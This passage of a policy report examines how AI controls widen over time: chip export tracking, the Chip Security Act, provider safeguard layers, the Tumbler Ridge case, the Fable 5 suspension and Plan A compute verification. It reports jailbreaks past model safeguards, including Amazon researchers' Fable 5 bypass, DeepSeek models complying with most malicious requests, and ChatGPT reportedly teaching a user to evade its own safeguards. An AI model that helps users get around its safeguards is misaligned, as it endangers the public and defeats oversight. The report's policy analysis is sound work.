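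Supporters of the bill used the smuggling as an argument for it. Heritage Foundation's *The AI Arms Race Has a Tracking Problem* cited the $2.5 billion in smuggled sales as proof that existing enforcement was insufficient. The American Security Fund and GeoComply, which sells location checks, also backed the bill. Their report, *Leveraging Existing Location Verification Technology to Adapt Export Controls*, said that smugglers rely on exporters being unable to compare a chip's stated destination with its real one. This is true, but GeoComply also stands to gain customers, as compliance companies did from the money-laundering rules.

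In March 2026 the Semiconductor Industry Association, to which Nvidia belongs, opposed the bill and called its tracking mandates "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". Nvidia objected on different grounds, with the slogan "No backdoors. No kill switches. No spyware." But Representative Bill Foster, a physicist and a sponsor of the bill, told MIT Technology Review that when he raised the technical questions privately, Nvidia's representatives reacted with "yeah, of course we can do this" (Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026)). They put nothing in writing, and Foster, as a sponsor, has an interest in tracking being seen as feasible. Still, in December 2025 Nvidia had announced a monitoring tool, Fleet Intelligence, that could at least indicate which country a chip was in, so the association probably overstated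 the difficulty.

In *The Chip Security Act*, CAIS Action Fund, which campaigns for the bill, responds to fears of kill switches by saying that the bill explicitly forbids them. But the sentence it quotes says only that nobody may read the bill as *requiring* a mechanism, such as a kill switch or geofencing, that may hinder what the chip can do. A company could still install one, and a later law could require it. Semiconductor Engineering's *Location Verification Becomes Much Bigger Concern For Chips* notes that mature methods can already show where a chip is and restrict where it works.

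The bill became milder as it moved through Congress. Rehman (2026), in *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act*, compares the original with the version that the House Foreign Affairs Committee passed in March 2026:

- The deadline for requiring basic mechanisms went from 180 days to a year.
- Officials got two years instead of one to assess stronger mechanisms, then up to two more to require them.
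- The word "shall" became "may" for the stronger mechanisms.
- Exporters need only one method from a list that the Commerce Department will settle, and the inspections on it are "periodic" and need not be random.

Rehman, who writes as an amateur, dislikes all of this and suspects that industry lobbying lengthened the deadlines. The department's choice from the list will probably matter more than the deadlines. Accepting attestations would mostly produce paperwork, whereas requiring signal timing would create a permanent channel between exported chips and servers that a regulator trusts.

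Cotton's bill could still have failed, as most bills do. In 2025 Nvidia, with help from the White House, successfully lobbied to keep a related measure, the Gain AI Act, out of the annual defence bill. In July 2026 senators prepared to add the Chip Security Act and two other chip bills to the next defence bill, according to *Beijing denounces US chip curbs as threat to global supply chains* (Chow, 2026). By mid-October the full House and the Senate Armed Services Committee had each passed a version of the defence bill (Cooper and Burke, 2026, *Important Asia Provisions in the House and Senate*).

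Nvidia then began requiring its customers to do much of what the bill would require of Nvidia itself. On 30 November it said that non-US cloud companies that specialise in renting out GPUs would have to use Fleet Intelligence, but it gave no start date. *Nvidia To Use Fleet Intelligence Tool To Combat GPU Smuggling* (Martin, 2026) lists the other changes, including a new national security team. The tool covers about 100,000 GPUs, less than a quarter of the number that Epoch AI thinks smugglers took to China in two years. The Information reports that Nvidia has also begun asking these cloud companies for lists of their customers before it allocates chips.

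On 3 December Tim Scott, who chairs the Senate Banking Committee, gave the last approval needed to add all three bills to the defence bill. *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China* (Faisal, 2026) describes two of them. The AI Overwatch Act would ban sales of Blackwell chips, the generation after the H200, for at least 18 months, let Congress block other licences and restrict remote access. The MATCH Act would limit sales and servicing of chipmaking machines, though negotiators had replaced a ban on servicing with a licence requirement. Congress has passed the defence bill every year for more than half a century, so the measures will very likely become law if they stay in the final text.

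### Leaks, bargaining and scandal

The sales limits pass the cause test for a ratchet in some years and not others. Nvidia's redesigned chips clearly caused the October 2023 revision, and the diffusion rule was a response to third-country routes. Both passed the growth test. The sales limits fail the reversal test, because the department that wrote them, under a new president, dropped the broadest one four months after publication and the H20 restriction after three months.

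Trade bargaining explains those reversals better than leaks do. Epoch AI estimates that smuggling increased from 2024 to 2025, so a government reacting only to leaks should have tightened controls throughout. Instead, the US restricted the H20 in April 2025 as it raised tariffs on China, then allowed sales again in July while the two countries were negotiating over Chinese rare earth exports. It later asked for a share of the revenue, first 15 percent of H20 sales and then 25 percent for the H200. A government wouldn't normally take a share of sales if it meant a control purely to keep dangerous technology away from an adversary. Chatham House's *AI export controls are not the best bargaining chip* (2026) accepts that the grey market is outgrowing the regulators, but concludes that governments should stop relying on any single point of control.

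But bargaining doesn't explain the tracking duties well. China gains nothing when Malaysian data centres have to report the location of their GPUs, and American negotiators have shown no sign of offering to remove the requirement. Tracking passes the cause test more easily. Smuggling was the stated reason for the secret trackers, the Chip Security Act and Nvidia's own rules, and the November rental rule was a response to a route that buyers had openly used. Tracking has also grown in breadth, from suspect shipments to a whole class of foreign cloud companies, and in depth, from where a chip is to who rents it.

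Evidence of smuggling was not enough to get a law passed. Newspapers had documented the trade by the summer of 2024, but Congress still left the Gain AI Act out of the defence bill in 2025. Opposing Nvidia became much less politically risky in November 2026, when its chief executive, Jensen Huang, briefly lost his job after reports of a relationship with Alice Huang, a former Megaspeed executive whom American officials reportedly suspect of links to Chinese intelligence. He told senators that he did not believe she was a spy and had given her no sensitive information. The three bills were already heading for the defence bill in July, before the scandal, but Scott first endorsed them publicly on the day Jensen Huang testified. At the hearing, Scott asked whether American companies could be trusted with such technology "without perpetual oversight" (Hendrix (2026), in *Transcript of Nvidia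 CEO Jensen Huang's Testimony Before the Senate Banking Committee*).

Tracking requirements haven't yet been tested by an attempt to reverse them. The Commerce Department could withdraw the rental rule as easily as it withdrew the diffusion rule, and Nvidia could drop its own requirements if demand for its chips weakened. A statute would be much harder to undo. The 1997 law on computer exports, for example, still applied in 2023. The sales ban in the AI Overwatch Act may lapse after 18 months, but the published deadlines in the committee's version include no comparable end date for the tracking duty.

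Foster told MIT Technology Review that in the new year he would introduce a stricter bill, under which anyone operating an advanced GPU would need a licence and a system would verify that licence before the chip could connect. He announced this before Congress had passed the Chip Security Act or could tell whether it worked.

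## Limits on who may use AI models, and the open-weight gap

Tracking a chip shows where it is, but not what people ask the models running on it to do. A company that runs its model on its own servers can see every request. OpenAI, Anthropic and other developers have used this access to add one kind of check after another.

| Layer | What the company does | Weakness it is meant to cover |
|---|---|---|
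| Refusals | Trains the model to decline dangerous requests | Without this training, a model will help with almost anything |
| Automated screening | Runs smaller AI systems, called classifiers, that read each exchange and block harmful ones | Users can get a model to drop its refusals |
| Identity checks | Gives vetted customers access that others don't get | A classifier can't tell a security engineer from a criminal who asks the same thing |
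| Longer data retention | Stores prompts and answers so that staff can study them | Some misuse shows up only across many exchanges |
| Referral to police | Reports users who seem likely to hurt someone | A banned user can open another account |

Anthropic wrote in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) that probably no provider can currently prevent all jailbreaking, which means getting past a model's safeguards. The company had used the first four layers when it released two versions of one model on 9 June 2026. The public got Claude Fable 5, which has heavy safeguards, while a small group of vetted organisations got Claude Mythos 5, which has fewer, so that they could find and fix software flaws. Anthropic also began to keep Fable 5 customers' data for 30 days. It acknowledged that this was a disadvantage with customers, since some businesses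 want zero data retention, a promise that the provider won't store their prompts and outputs.

In theory, adding layers of control quickly reduces the share of harmful requests that get through. Suppose, with invented figures, that refusals stop 90 percent of harmful requests, a classifier stops 90 percent of the rest, and staff who review stored data catch 80 percent of what is left. Then 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.2, or 0.2 percent, gets through. The real figure would be higher, because a request that gets past the model's refusals may well get past the classifier too. Adding layers also blocks more honest requests. If refusals and the classifier each stop 3 percent of them, almost 6 percent fail.

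Anthropic said at launch that people would find jailbreaks, and it planned its safeguards around that. The added layers of safeguards therefore came mostly from foresight, which makes them a weak example of a ratchet. Referral to police grew differently.

### The Tumbler Ridge account

On 10 February 2026 an 18-year-old in Tumbler Ridge, a small town in British Columbia, killed her mother and stepbrother at home. She then killed five children and a teacher at the local secondary school before killing herself. DW reported that OpenAI had found her ChatGPT account through its abuse detection systems and banned it in June 2025. According to CIPPIC, a Canadian technology law clinic, automated systems had flagged conversations about gun violence.

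OpenAI considered telling the police but decided against it. Seekyoursounds reported that the company judged the conversations did not meet its policy's threshold of "an imminent and credible risk of serious physical harm to others". The company said it tried not to over-report, partly because police visits can distress people. It contacted the Royal Canadian Mounted Police (RCMP) only after the attack, the force confirmed (*RCMP confirm police were contacted about Tumbler Ridge shooter’s ChatGPT*, 2026). The provincial government says that OpenAI met its officials the day after the shooting and did not mention the account.

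The ban had not kept her off ChatGPT either. She had a second account, which OpenAI found only when the police published her name, according to CFJC Today's *OpenAI says Tumbler Ridge shooter evaded ban with second ChatGPT account* (2026).

Canada's AI minister summoned OpenAI's representatives to Ottawa, and on 26 February the company announced changes. It loosened its criteria for telling the police, so that a user no longer has to have discussed a target, a method and a time. It also promised a direct contact for Canadian police and better detection of banned users who come back. OpenAI said the new criteria would have led it to report the account it banned in June.

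In September British Columbia sued OpenAI in California, asserting that "one telephone call to the RCMP could have prevented the tragedy" (Owen (2026), in *B.C. sues OpenAI*). That week an American journalist reported that ChatGPT had taught the shooter how to get around its safeguards, and the federal government said this raised "serious questions" (Vennavally-Rao (2026), in *Ottawa says Tumbler Ridge ChatGPT report raises ‘serious questions’ about OpenAI*). The Canadian Press (2026) reported in October that OpenAI was also contesting an order from the province's privacy commissioner to hand over documents about the case.

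The new criteria meet the cause test and the growth test for a ratchet. They will also produce more needless reports, as an example with invented figures shows. Suppose that 20 of 100 million users are planning an attack. Under a strict policy the company reports 18 of them and one in 100,000 of everyone else, which is 1,018 reports. Under a looser policy it reports 19 of them and one in 10,000 of everyone else, which is 10,019 reports. The looser policy finds one more attacker but leads to about 9,000 more police visits. Some people would accept that to prevent a massacre, but the police would also have to pick out 19 dangerous people from about 10,000.

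OpenAI now has much the same incentives as the banks in Takáts's model. British Columbia is suing it over a report it didn't make, and a user who gets a pointless visit from the police is far less likely to sue. The figures don't excuse the decision in June, though, because OpenAI had more than an automated flag. It had reviewed the account closely enough to consider calling the police.

### Eighteen days without Fable

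The restrictions on Fable go back to a model that Anthropic had chosen not to release publicly, although the American government had already been fighting the company since February 2026 over its work for the Defense Department. In April 2026 Anthropic announced that Claude Mythos Preview had found thousands of serious flaws in software, including some in every major operating system and web browser. It gave the model only to selected partners, through Project Glasswing, so that the software industry had time to prepare. The programmer Simon Willison thought the restriction sounded necessary (Willison (2026), in *Anthropic’s Project Glasswing*).

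President Trump responded on 2 June with an executive order, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (White House, 2026). It told agencies to develop a classified test of models' hacking skills and left the director of the National Security Agency to decide which models count as "covered frontier models". Agencies also had to design a voluntary framework under which developers could give the government access to such a model for up to 30 days before other partners got it. The order says this part does not authorise a "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement".

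Ten days later the Commerce Department used export controls to bar all foreign nationals from using Fable 5 and Mythos 5, which had been released three days earlier. The directive applied inside and outside the United States and covered Anthropic's own foreign employees. American law can treat sharing controlled technology with a foreigner inside the country as an export. Anthropic had no reliable way to check nationality in real time, so it switched both models off for everyone. Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* calls this the first known American use of export controls on a particular frontier model.

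Researchers at Amazon had found a way past some of Fable 5's safeguards. Anthropic says in *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) that the method exposed only routine defensive work, and that weaker models it tested, including its own and OpenAI's, could identify the same flaws. But a senior government official told Fox Business that Anthropic's "recklessness" in dealing with vulnerabilities had damaged trust (Lawrence (2026), in *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models*). The directive gave no details of the security concern, so outsiders can't compare the two accounts with much confidence.

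Anthropic objected that if one narrow jailbreak justified a recall, no company could release a new model. The objection has merit, because every model would fail a standard of zero jailbreaks, but the company was also defending its own product. Officials who learn of a bypass three days after a launch can't know how extensive it is, and a short suspension while they find out is easier to defend than a permanent one.

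The department lifted the controls on 30 June. It stated that "a license is no longer required", according to Fox Business' *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions*. By then Anthropic had trained a new classifier that blocked the reported technique more than 99 percent of the time, but also blocked harmless coding requests more often than before. It had also promised the government early access to its most capable models and their safeguards, staff to help test them, and prompt warnings of serious jailbreaks.

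No published rule followed. The administration finished the voluntary framework in August and showed it to a few companies, but had no plans to release it (Forlini, 2026). It was still secret in September, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*. It was also still secret in mid-October, when Conner (2026) pointed out in *The Many Open Questions* that outsiders could not tell which models it covered.

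Even so, practice had changed. At the government's request, OpenAI released GPT-5.6 on 26 June only to a small group whose names it had shared with the government. OpenAI said it did not want this to become "the long-term default" (quoted in RANE's *From Laissez Faire to Licensing*, 2026). The administration cleared a general release on 8 July. *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*, from the left-leaning Center for American Progress, argues that after the action against Anthropic no company could treat such a request as optional. *What Should Be Done* (2026), from the right-leaning Foundation for American Innovation, reached the same conclusion. Both think tanks have a point, though a 12-day delay is a mild form of licensing.

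The episode meets only some of the tests for a ratchet. A leak caused the tightening. The formal control ended after 18 days, so it fails the reversal test, but the stricter classifier and the habit of asking the government first both outlasted it. An informal practice may be harder to reverse than a rule because it has no text for a court to strike down or Congress to repeal, but it may also lapse under the next president. The Atlantic Council's *The Fable 5 shutdown and the troubling precedent it sets* argues for a statute because officials can undo executive measures as easily as they make them. Anthropic also says that the government should be able to block unsafe releases under a clear law.

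The directive may have the side effect of encouraging identity checks. Had Anthropic known its users' nationalities, it could have cut off foreigners and kept the service running for Americans. Every provider now has a commercial reason to collect that information, and once providers have it, the next order of this kind will be much easier to impose, which is an example of Volokh's cost-lowering slope.

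Anthropic has loosened some of its own safeguards. It launched Fable 5 with a deliberately broad biology classifier, then rewrote the classifier's rules over several weeks to let more harmless research through, as it explains in *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards*. It also apologised for hiding from users when some safeguards took effect, after AI researchers complained (Fortune, 2026). Paying customers notice when a safeguard blocks legitimate work, and they can switch to another provider.

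Anthropic is also drafting a scale for the severity of jailbreaks with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and others. It would score how much a jailbreak lets someone do beyond what existing tools allow, how many kinds of attack it helps with, how little effort it needs and how easily others could find it. Based on Anthropic's evidence, the Amazon finding would score close to zero on the first measure. A government that accepted such a scale could ignore minor jailbreaks without seeming careless, but the scale would be used to judge the same companies that are writing it.

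### What published weights leave open

Most of the layers in the table exist only on the provider's servers. Someone who runs their own copy of an open-weight model faces no classifier or identity check, leaves no stored record and has no account to ban. The model is still trained to refuse some requests, but the user can retrain it to comply. Its refusals may also be weak to begin with. In September 2025 the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the American government's AI testing body, tested models from the Chinese company DeepSeek. When testers used a common jailbreak, DeepSeek's most secure model complied with 94 percent of overtly malicious requests, compared with 8 percent for the American models tested.

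Open-weight models limit what provider-side checks can achieve. If Fable 5 refuses a request that an open model can handle, a determined user can switch to the open model with only some inconvenience. One of the weaker models that reproduced the Amazon findings was Kimi K2.7, from a Chinese family of open-weight models. The checks matter as long as closed models have skills that open models lack.

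Nobody knows exactly how long that is. Epoch AI estimated in late 2024 that the best open models were about a year behind the best closed ones, and in October 2025 that they were about three months behind on average. The two estimates used different measures, so the gap may have narrowed by less than they suggest. The best open-weight models are now Chinese and still some months behind. Benchmarks may also overstate their abilities, because a developer can train for a well-known test more easily than for everything people want from a model.

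American policy has mostly not restricted open-weight models. In 2024 an agency of the Commerce Department recommended monitoring them before considering any restriction. The diffusion rule of January 2025 would have controlled exports of the most powerful closed models' weights but exempted published weights. Some proposals are stricter, including one called Plan A, which would ban open-weight models.

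China, which publishes most of the leading open models, may do more to restrict them than the United States. Officials there began private talks in June about limiting foreign access to the country's best models, open and closed. Gradient Flow's *What We Actually Know About China’s AI Export Controls* describes options that ranged from simple registration to keeping the most capable future models at home. On 16 October two ministries published a draft list of export controls. 荣 (2026), in *跑不了了，中国“AI禁令”震动全球*, explains that it would restrict the core technology of a large model that meets any one of these conditions:

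- It took at least 10²⁶ operations to train.
- It has at least two trillion parameters, the numbers that make up its weights.
- It ranks among the ten most capable in the world.

The ranking condition avoids the main weakness of a fixed threshold because a place in the top ten stays meaningful as computing gets cheaper, but somebody still has to choose the ranking.

The draft would exempt technology already made public through open-source release or academic papers. Three Chinese models, Kimi K3, Qwen3.8-Max and ERNIE 5.0, have more than two trillion parameters. The draft would cover ERNIE 5.0 because it is closed, but would exempt the published versions of the other two. DeepSeek-V4-Pro, which has 1.6 trillion parameters and ranks in the top ten, would also be exempt because anyone can already download it. The draft would not apply to foreigners who use Chinese models through an app or over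 the internet.

It is unclear how Beijing will treat future open models. AsiaOne reported in "Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry" (October 2026) that open-source exports would get simplified licensing. If that means developers need permission before publishing a model above the thresholds, Beijing could slow open releases without banning them.

Misuse was one motive, but probably not the main one. 荣 traces much of the policy to Manus, an AI company that developed its product in China, moved to Singapore in 2025 and agreed to sell itself to Meta for at least $2 billion. Chinese authorities ordered the parties to cancel the sale in April 2026. The draft is partly a response to this kind of leak, where a company moves abroad to avoid a rule. But existing investment rules had already stopped the sale, so the response was out of proportion to the leak.

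### Withholding the technology or preparing for its spread

*Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), by Center for AI Safety director Dan Hendrycks, former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt and technology executive Alexandr Wang, argues that governments should treat powerful AI roughly as they treat the ingredients of nuclear and chemical weapons. Under its nonproliferation plan, governments would know where every advanced chip is, developers would guard their models' weights against theft, and providers would build in safeguards and check the identity of anyone who wants help with dangerous subjects such as virology. The paper also opposes publishing the weights of any model that could help someone cause mass casualties, because nobody can take the weights back once they are published.

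Helen Toner, a researcher at CSET and a former member of OpenAI's board, thinks this approach will eventually fail. The first company to reach a dangerous capability may spend a fortune, but the cost of matching it falls every year, as the arithmetic of computing thresholds shows. In *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse* (2025), she calls the interval before a capability becomes widely available an "adaptation buffer" and wants governments to use it to build defences. She predicts that holding the capability back for good would require controls on ever more people and ever smaller computers, which this report calls a ratchet.

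In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), the Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue more broadly that a model writing an email usually lacks the information to distinguish marketing from fraud, because the difference lies in how somebody uses the email. They would put defences where the harm occurs, for example by filtering email and having companies test their software before attackers do. They also warn that restricting AI to a few licensed firms concentrates power and creates single points of failure.

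The best reply from the nonproliferation side is that a software company can write a patch in days, but a vaccine takes months at best to develop, and more time to manufacture and distribute. If open models really are a few months behind, the delay that access limits provide would end long before defences against a biological weapon were ready. Temporary controls can also be worthwhile. Encryption controls slowed the spread of strong encryption for years, even though anyone could download PGP.

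Supporters of adaptation can answer that a longer delay protects no one unless it is used to prepare. They can also point to defences that work whichever AI model an attacker uses, if any, such as screening orders for synthetic DNA and watching for outbreaks. But adaptation is politically difficult. A government can impose a restriction in an afternoon, as the Commerce Department did with Fable 5, while preparing hospitals takes years of spending, and politicians win few votes for preventing an outbreak.

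The two positions are closer than their labels suggest, because a buffer exists only if somebody withholds the capability for a while. Project Glasswing combined the two approaches, since Anthropic held Mythos back while its partners used the time to look for flaws. The June executive order also combines them. Besides the testing framework, it orders agencies to help rural hospitals, community banks and local utilities get defensive tools, and sets up a clearinghouse to coordinate the repair of software flaws.

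The two camps still disagree about what to do if the time runs out before the defences are ready. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang would have reason to tighten the controls, while Toner's argument implies that each extension will have greater drawbacks and last for less time. The question is nearly a practical one for Mythos. If open models are three to 12 months behind, they would match the skills Anthropic announced in April 2026 sometime between July 2026 and April 2027.

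## How much a control must see in order to work

Toner warned about ever wider controls. In July 2026 AI Futures Project, a group that wants to hold back superintelligence (AI far more capable than any person), published an unusually detailed account of how wide the controls would need to be to do that. Its year-by-year scenario, *AI 2040*, describes the United States and China agreeing to delay superintelligence from 2030 to 2040. The group recommends this agreement, which it calls Plan A, but does not forecast that it will happen.

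The blogger Scott Alexander, who wrote some of the plan's text, explains how it would work in Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* (2026). Neither government would trust the other, so each would need to check for itself that the other was complying. They would jointly control the supply of new AI chips, which is feasible because only a few companies design them and only a few factories make them. They would find existing chips through sales records and the heavy power use of large data centres, then move them to licensed sites that the other country's auditors could inspect. Monitoring equipment there would show both sides what the chips were doing. Alexander thinks preparation would take one to two years.

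Companies could keep training and selling AI up to a ceiling that the two countries raised jointly. They would have to publish their research, and after 2030 they could not train new open-weight models. Inspectors would monitor both the chips that train models and the chips that answer customers' questions, because the same chips can do both jobs. This monitoring turned the debate over the arms-control proposal into an argument about surveillance.

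By the plan's estimate, the two governments could find 98.5 percent of existing chips, and a secret project using the other 1.5 percent would need more than a decade to gain a decisive advantage. Rodriguez and Cox, summarising the plan, estimate that about 99 percent of AI computing power is in large data centres that governments could declare. They expect verification to add perhaps 0.1 to 1 percent to the cost of each new data centre.

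Finding 98.5 percent of the chips would be difficult. By Epoch AI's median estimate, smuggled chips supplied about a third of China's AI computing power at the end of 2025, and sales records would show many of those chips in other countries. Some are probably in big data centres that an inspector would find anyway. The AI Futures Project acknowledges that its modelling of secret projects is still very uncertain and that its members disagreed about it.

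### Uranium, pills and prompts

Uranium is the usual precedent for tracking a dangerous material, but critics think it fits AI chips badly. Uranium is used in bulk mainly for bombs and electricity, so inspectors can watch enrichment plants without learning anything about the people who use the electricity. AI chips, however, run almost any kind of software. Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues (2026), who are trying to make inspection work, agree in *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* that computing power mixes civilian and military uses much more than nuclear material does.

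How much a control must see depends on what the inspector needs to know. Anthony Aguirre of the Future of Life Institute proposes, in Keep the Future Human's *How to not build AGI*, a worldwide cap of 10²⁷ operations on the computation that goes into any AI output. Inspectors could check compliance from readings of how much computation the chips had done, without seeing the data or the model. Aguirre says this would involve a handful of large companies and no "privacy-shattering surveillance".

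That is probably right for a limit on size. But Plan A also has rules about what a computation is for, and nobody can enforce those by counting operations. For example, regulators would ban the most dangerous lines of research, and an inspector checking whether a company was pursuing one would need to know what its computers were working on.

*AI 2040: Is it Actually a Deal?*, a forum post replying to the plan, objects that optical taps, which copy the light passing through a cable, would give governments physical access to prompts and answers in readable form. The plan predicts that almost everyone will run their businesses, design their products and fight their elections with AI advice, so the taps would cover most of economic life. The post compares them to a law giving the government access to every file on your computer.

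Plan A allows zero data retention, but only for weaker models and in small amounts. According to the critic, it would cap the computing power available to consumers with zero retention at the equivalent of 100,000 H100 chips worldwide, or about one chip for every 80,000 people. Another 100 million could run with "probabilistic" zero retention, and up to 100 billion without zero retention. If companies used the full allowance, 99.9 percent of the computing power would come with no promise of deletion.

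The ban on open-weight models makes this worse by removing the main alternative to monitored AI. Alexander replies that the ban would not require searching anyone's computer, since it applies to the companies that train the models. He also doubts that companies would give models away for much longer, because a leading one already costs more than $100 million to train. The critic answers that published weights also let a medium-sized firm run a model on its own servers, or let a customer buy from a provider that specialises in privacy. Few people do this now, but the option may protect everyone else, as strong encryption does. Using a private tool looks suspicious if only a few people use it.

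Alexander's longer defence of Plan A, *AI Chip Regulation Is Not A Dystopian Surveillance State* (Astral Codex Ten), points out that the plan's registration and inspection duties would fall on chip factories, chip buyers and data centres. It compares them to the American rules for controlled medicines such as Xanax, which require drug factories and pharmacies to register with the government, submit to inspection and prove that their premises are secure. Those rules cause paperwork and occasional shortages, but most people who don't make or use the drugs never notice them. Alexander guesses that Plan A would raise chip prices by a few percent and move the industry from about the 50th to the 95th percentile for annoying regulation.

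The comparison with prescription drugs works for factories and warehouses but less well for users, because pharmacies also enter each sale in a database that every doctor in the state can search, as Alexander mentions. The AI equivalent would be a log of prompts, which would reveal far more about someone than a prescription for Xanax.

Alexander also argues that people already live with much of what they fear from Plan A. When the American government allowed H200 sales in January 2026, it made chipmakers check their customers and their customers' customers, and hardly anyone protested. OpenAI's staff already read flagged conversations and debate whether to call the police. Alexander is right that the critics are inconsistent, but this is weak reassurance, because Higgs's ratchet works partly by getting people used to wider powers.

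Séb Krier, who works at an AI company, made a different objection. He thinks the plan would give the state the structures it needs for "deep repression and control", and that the plan's checks would detect a country cheating on the deal but wouldn't stop a government from abusing the taps. *Our response to Séb Krier on Plan A* argues that Washington can already see what goes on in data centres if it wants to, and can cut off a company's revenue with export controls. It argues that the taps would spread power, because the public and foreign governments would see what only the American government can see now.

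This reply leaves out the difference between a power that officials use case by case and a channel that is always open. Today officials generally need a legal reason to demand someone's conversations, the company can fight the demand in court, and the text may no longer exist. A government with a readable tap could read conversations directly, without these obstacles.

In the comments under *Is it Actually a Deal?*, one author conceded further that Plan A "would still work OK" without the open-weight ban and with much more private use. An author also conceded that without the ban, terrorists would probably engineer pandemics eventually, but hoped that better defences would prevent the worst. Nobody named a comparable drawback to allowing more private use, so it is hard to see why the published plan allows so little.

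### Phones, gaming cards and cheaper training

Plan A can leave people's own devices alone only while those devices are nearly useless for training a dangerous model, as they are now. An H100 AI chip costs about $40,000, and small chips scattered around the world work badly together because they exchange data too slowly. According to Astral Codex Ten, the largest successful training run spread across separate locations has reached about 0.1 percent of the scale of a leading model, and even that run used AI chips. Plan A estimates that training one leading model would take 5 to 10 percent of all the phones and computers in the world, which is more than even the Chinese government could organise in secret.

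They say this could change if the production of consumer devices looked likely to reach about twice its current level. Governments might then have to cap production and make manufacturers trade permits, or require new chips that can't train AI. At current growth rates that would happen in the mid-2030s, though an AI-driven boom could bring it forward. Alexander stresses that nobody would need a licence for a laptop, but buyers would pay a tax until manufacturers had redesigned the chips.

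Even so, a control on a few dozen companies would have become a control on everyone who buys a phone. It would pass the growth test for a ratchet but probably fail the cause test, because a growing supply of chips would trigger the expansion even without any evasion. It is also unusual for a control's designers to announce its next expansion in advance.

The estimate of 5 to 10 percent assumes a frontier model. If the computation needed to match a given model falls threefold each year, as in the earlier example, matching that model after three years would take only 0.2 to 0.4 percent of the world's devices. This is one reason Plan A aims to slow the discovery of more efficient training methods as well as the spread of chips.

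Gaming computers are also a bigger concern than phones, because their graphics cards are closely related to AI chips. IAPS's *Are Consumer GPUs a Problem for US Export Controls?* cites reports that Chinese workshops already add memory to these cards for AI work. It estimates that a well-funded buyer could assemble a supercomputer from hundreds of thousands or even millions of them over ten years. Gamers would therefore probably be the first consumers to face a new limit.

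Making chips that block AI training would be difficult. In 2021 Nvidia sold gaming cards that slowed down when mining the cryptocurrency Ethereum. Within weeks it accidentally released software that lifted the limit on one model, and by 2022 miners could remove it from most of the others. AI training would be harder to block than mining, because it consists mostly of multiplying grids of numbers, which games also do. One reader of Astral Codex Ten, who runs old server hardware at home, feared such chips more than registration, because they would control what people could do with machines they owned. Schneier makes much the same complaint about New York's printer law.

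Two trends that Aguirre cites suggest how quickly a control on training would have to widen. The cost of a given amount of computing has fallen by about 30 percent a year, and one study found that the computation needed to reach a given score at recognising images fell 2.5-fold a year. If both trends applied to today's models, the cost of a training run would shrink each year to 0.7 / 2.5, or 28 percent, of what it was:

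| Years from now | Cost of a run that costs $100 million today | Who could pay for it |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | $100 million | Large companies and governments |
| 3 | $2.2 million | A university or medium-sized company |
| 5 | $170,000 | A small business |
| 8 | $3,800 | Many households |

The second trend comes from an older kind of AI, so the dates could easily be wrong by several years. The direction is much less doubtful, and Aguirre concedes that his cap would catch smaller and smaller clusters of chips as hardware improved. Alexander writes that stopping the march of technology entirely could require "authoritarian-seeming interventions". Plan A therefore has a time limit of a decade or two. Its supporters and Toner agree on this more than one might expect. A control on training can stay narrow if it is temporary, but it has to cover more people the longer it lasts.

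Some readers wanted to control ideas as well as chips. In the discussion the AI Futures Project opened when it published the plan, one commenter predicted that researchers would find a method efficient enough to produce dangerous AI on modest hardware. The commenter wanted governments to restrict teaching and publication, as the United States has long done with military radar. One of the plan's authors thought this would damage public debate about AI's risks but was "open to doing the more hardcore thing" if the political will appeared. Another commenter pointed out that if only the two governments knew the method, each could use it in secret, and neither would have a reason to trust the deal. In the United States, these restrictions would also face the free speech argument that Bernstein made for his encryption program.

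### What the inspector learns

A control can cover many people without learning much about any of them. The designs on offer differ a great deal in this respect:

| Design | What the inspector learns | Main weakness | State in 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Registers of chips and sites | Who owns the chips and where they are | Hidden sites; says nothing about use | Partly in use through export rules |
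| Checks built into chips | How much the chips calculate and which others they connect to | Owners may tamper with them; whoever issues the licences can switch chips off | Phones have similar features, but nobody has shown that they would hold against a state |
| Taps that send only fingerprints of the data | Whether sampled work matches what the company declared | The company must store everything | Designs, with no device built as of April |
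| Mathematical proofs about AI computations | That a particular statement is true | Far too much extra computation for large models | Research |
| Age tokens | That a user is over a certain age | Users can lend them | Trials and early products |

Registers cost little and intrude on few people because the industry has so few choke points. The United Nations (2025) agrees with Sastry and colleagues that chips are easier to watch than data or algorithms. *Verification for International AI Governance* (2025) concludes that within a few years governments could verify what data centres are doing, but that mobile devices would be much harder to check.

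Checks built into a chip could restrict more than a register does, while showing an inspector only quantities. Aguirre describes chips that connect only to others on an approved list, or that stop after a set amount of work until they receive a new licence. Anyone who can withhold that licence can shut the chip down. Plan A aims eventually to let either government halt the other's data centres. *Is it Actually a Deal?* asks how the two governments would settle a dispute before one of them did so, and finds only a scene in which the two presidents yell at each other.

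The chips would also have to withstand tampering by governments. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (2025) treats this and the privacy of chip owners as open problems. Vipra argues in *The threat of on-chip AI hardware controls* that a country forced to buy monitored American chips could never be sure that the United States wasn't making unmonitored ones for itself.

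Cankaya and colleagues avoid the need for a chip that both sides trust. Their tap relies on hashing, a calculation that turns any file into a short string of characters. The same file always gives the same string, the smallest change gives a different one, and nobody can rebuild the file from the string. The inspection would go like this:

1. A device at the edge of the data centre hashes everything that enters or leaves and sends the hashes to the inspector. A splitter in the cable lets the company see exactly what the inspector receives.
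2. The company keeps the original prompts and answers.
3. The inspector later picks some hashes at random, and the company puts the matching originals into a sealed facility.
4. Computers in the facility rerun the work and report only whether it matches what the company declared and follows the rules.

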